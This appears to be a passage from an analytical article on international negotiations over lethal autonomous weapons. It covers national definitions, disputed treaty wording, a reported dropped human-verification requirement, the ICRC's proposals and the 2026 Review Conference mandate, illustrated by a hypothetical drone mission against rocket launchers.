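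China proposed to the Geneva expert group in 2022 that states separate "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. It described an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, works without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that take it beyond human expectations. China appears to support a ban, but the ban would cover very little if a weapon needed all these features. On that reading, the launcher system, which attacks one type of vehicle and shuts down after two hours, would be acceptable even if it hit two lorries for every launcher, unless its error rate alone made it indiscriminate.

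Russia has long argued in Geneva that existing law is sufficient. Its papers to the expert group have described lethal autonomous weapons as unmanned devices, "other than ordnance", that carry out missions without any operator involvement. A Harpy, which destroys itself when it hits a radar, is arguably ordnance, so it would fall outside that definition. A reusable drone that searched the same area and released four missiles would fall inside it, although both would choose their own targets. Russia has an immediate interest in how states define these weapons. Just Security reports that Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a drone Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous, and that it can reportedly select and attack targets without a link to an operator.

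Israel has set out its public position largely in statements to the same group. It says that people will apply judgement throughout the life of such a weapon, including its development and testing, and that the existing law of armed conflict is adequate. Counting judgement during development makes the standard much easier to meet. An engineer who decided years ago how the weapon should tell a launcher from a lorry would have contributed to the decision to fire, but could not have known that refugees would move into a farmhouse on the evening of an attack.

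These policies are more alike than the diplomatic disputes suggest. As published, none requires a person to look at each vehicle before the system attacks it.

### The words in the Geneva text

The Geneva expert group has been working on a draft that its chair revises between meetings. Much of the argument is about which weapons the draft should cover. Some versions described a system that can "identify and/or select, and engage" a target, while some states preferred "identify, select and engage", which would cover only systems that perform all three functions.

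The launcher system performs all three, so either wording covers it. But an armed force could divide the work between two drones. One could search the square and mark 29 vehicles as launchers, and the other could select four of them and attack. Neither drone would perform all three functions. If the text requires a single weapon to do so, a state could argue that neither drone is covered, although the lorries among the 29 would be in the same danger. That argument is harder to make if the text says "and/or" or treats connected machines as one system.

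States have also discussed excluding weapons that people use against preselected targets. This would keep cruise missiles and bombs with fixed coordinates out of a text about weapons that select their own targets, which is reasonable if "preselected" means a particular object. But if a government could claim to have preselected "the enemy's rocket launchers", the exclusion would also exempt the launcher mission and most other autonomous weapons. The exclusion therefore has to be limited to individual objects, and the text has to specify what happens when the chosen launcher drives away and the weapon finds something similar in its place.

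The draft described the human role as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The United States prefers the word "judgement", while many other governments and campaigners want "control". A commander can exercise judgement before launch and then lose contact with the weapon, whereas control more naturally suggests that someone can still intervene. Using both words would suggest that the launcher mission needs a considered mandate and some means of recall, or at least a permission that expires unless renewed. But "context-appropriate" weakens this requirement, because a government could argue that in a jammed area, limits on time and place are all the control the context allows.

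In September 2026 the expert group agreed on elements for a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. According to Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian report on a Washington Post investigation, three people familiar with the closed meetings told the Post that the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours on the last day getting provisions removed. These included requirements that AI systems work predictably and reliably, a clause on ethical considerations, and a duty for a person to verify military targets identified by AI before a strike. Each of the two delegations had about 10 lawyers, twice as many as others, and proposed changes faster than smaller delegations could respond.

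This account is second-hand and comes from anonymous sources, who may well have opposed the changes. If it is right, dropping the duty to verify was by far the most important change for the lorries. The duty would have required a person to check each of the 29 vehicles that the system reported after one look. The mission would then no longer have been autonomous, since a weapon that needs a person to verify each target is not selecting targets by itself. Governments that want to keep such weapons could hardly have accepted this duty, whatever they thought of the other clauses.

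Predictability and reliability are less drastic requirements. A commander could satisfy them by testing the system in the right conditions and knowing how often it mistakes a lorry for a launcher. Even with the words removed, commanders still need this knowledge, because the duty of precautions already requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify targets, and an attacker who knows nothing about a system's error rate has hardly done so. But an explicit requirement would have let other states ask for the test results.

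### Whether the existing law is enough

One American argument against new binding rules is that the law of armed conflict already covers autonomous weapons. Distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to an attack with an autonomous weapon as they do to one with a rifle, so an indiscriminate attack is already unlawful. Supporters of this view add that banning a technology may also outlaw its better uses, such as Wood's armed drone, which kills fewer civilians in a command centre than a bomb would. They would rather develop good practice under the current rules. The June memorandum likewise presents AI as a way to make operations more precise and reduce harm to civilians.

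The ICRC agrees that existing law applies but thinks it leaves too much unsettled. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently foresee, bans those designed or used to target people directly, and restricts the rest.

The ban on unpredictable weapons would not necessarily cover the launcher system. If the software had not changed since engineers tested it, and the tests covered similar vehicles and terrain, a commander could usefully predict its behaviour, including roughly how many lorries it would hit. He could not do so if the system kept learning over the square and adjusted its own profile. Much would also depend on whether "predictable" applies to the average result or to each strike, because no commander could know in advance which lorry would carry the misleading load of pipes.

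The ban on targeting people would also allow the mission, even if a crew is asleep in the cab, because the system searches for vehicles. It would forbid a mandate to attack the crew once they had left the launcher. Existing law lets a sniper shoot the enemy soldier bathing in the river, and in the American view, a machine that could reliably recognise him as one could do the same. The ICRC's rule would protect him from the machine without changing what the sniper may do. It would also protect a farmer whom the machine mistook for a soldier, which is a stronger reason for the rule in places where fighters wear no uniform.

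The ICRC's further demand, that armed forces keep autonomous weapons away from civilians altogether, would stop the launcher mission. The United States can fairly object that this forbids some attacks that would be lawful today, such as one in which the system takes three independent looks and mistakes a lorry for a launcher about once in 125 missions.

The claim that existing law suffices is weaker where states or lawyers disagree about what the law requires. Norway and France differ on how certain an attacker must be, and lawyers still dispute whether people can finish verifying targets before launch. A new instrument could settle such questions without banning anything, but it would have to do more than restate that existing law applies. The elements that survived in September are reportedly weakest on these practical points.

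### Two more years in Geneva

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The treaty's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November, gave the expert group a mandate to develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028 but left its legal form open. The experts are due to recommend in 2028 whether it should become a binding protocol, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews.

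Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity to begin negotiating one immediately, according to a separate Anews report. They were comparing the outcome with different alternatives. A mandate to elaborate an instrument is progress after more than a decade of discussion, but it does not commit anyone to be bound by that instrument.

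Support for a treaty is broad. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty at the conference. But the weapons convention works by consensus, so a few objections can block a proposal. The United States and Russia reportedly opposed an immediate mandate for binding rules. The conference had met to review the convention, but procedural disputes prevented a formal review.

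The rules for the launcher mission will stay the same until at least 2028. A commander who launched it next year would be bound by the existing law of armed conflict, national policy and the rules of engagement. If the experts then recommended a political declaration, a government that broke it would face criticism, whereas a protocol would make the same conduct a treaty violation, but only for states that had accepted it.

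Campaigners have suggested the General Assembly as another forum, because no single state can block a vote there. Most states also went outside the convention to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. A treaty made that way could include the human check on each target that was reportedly dropped in September. But it would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined, and a lorry driver in the square would gain that protection only if the state whose forces launched the system had joined.
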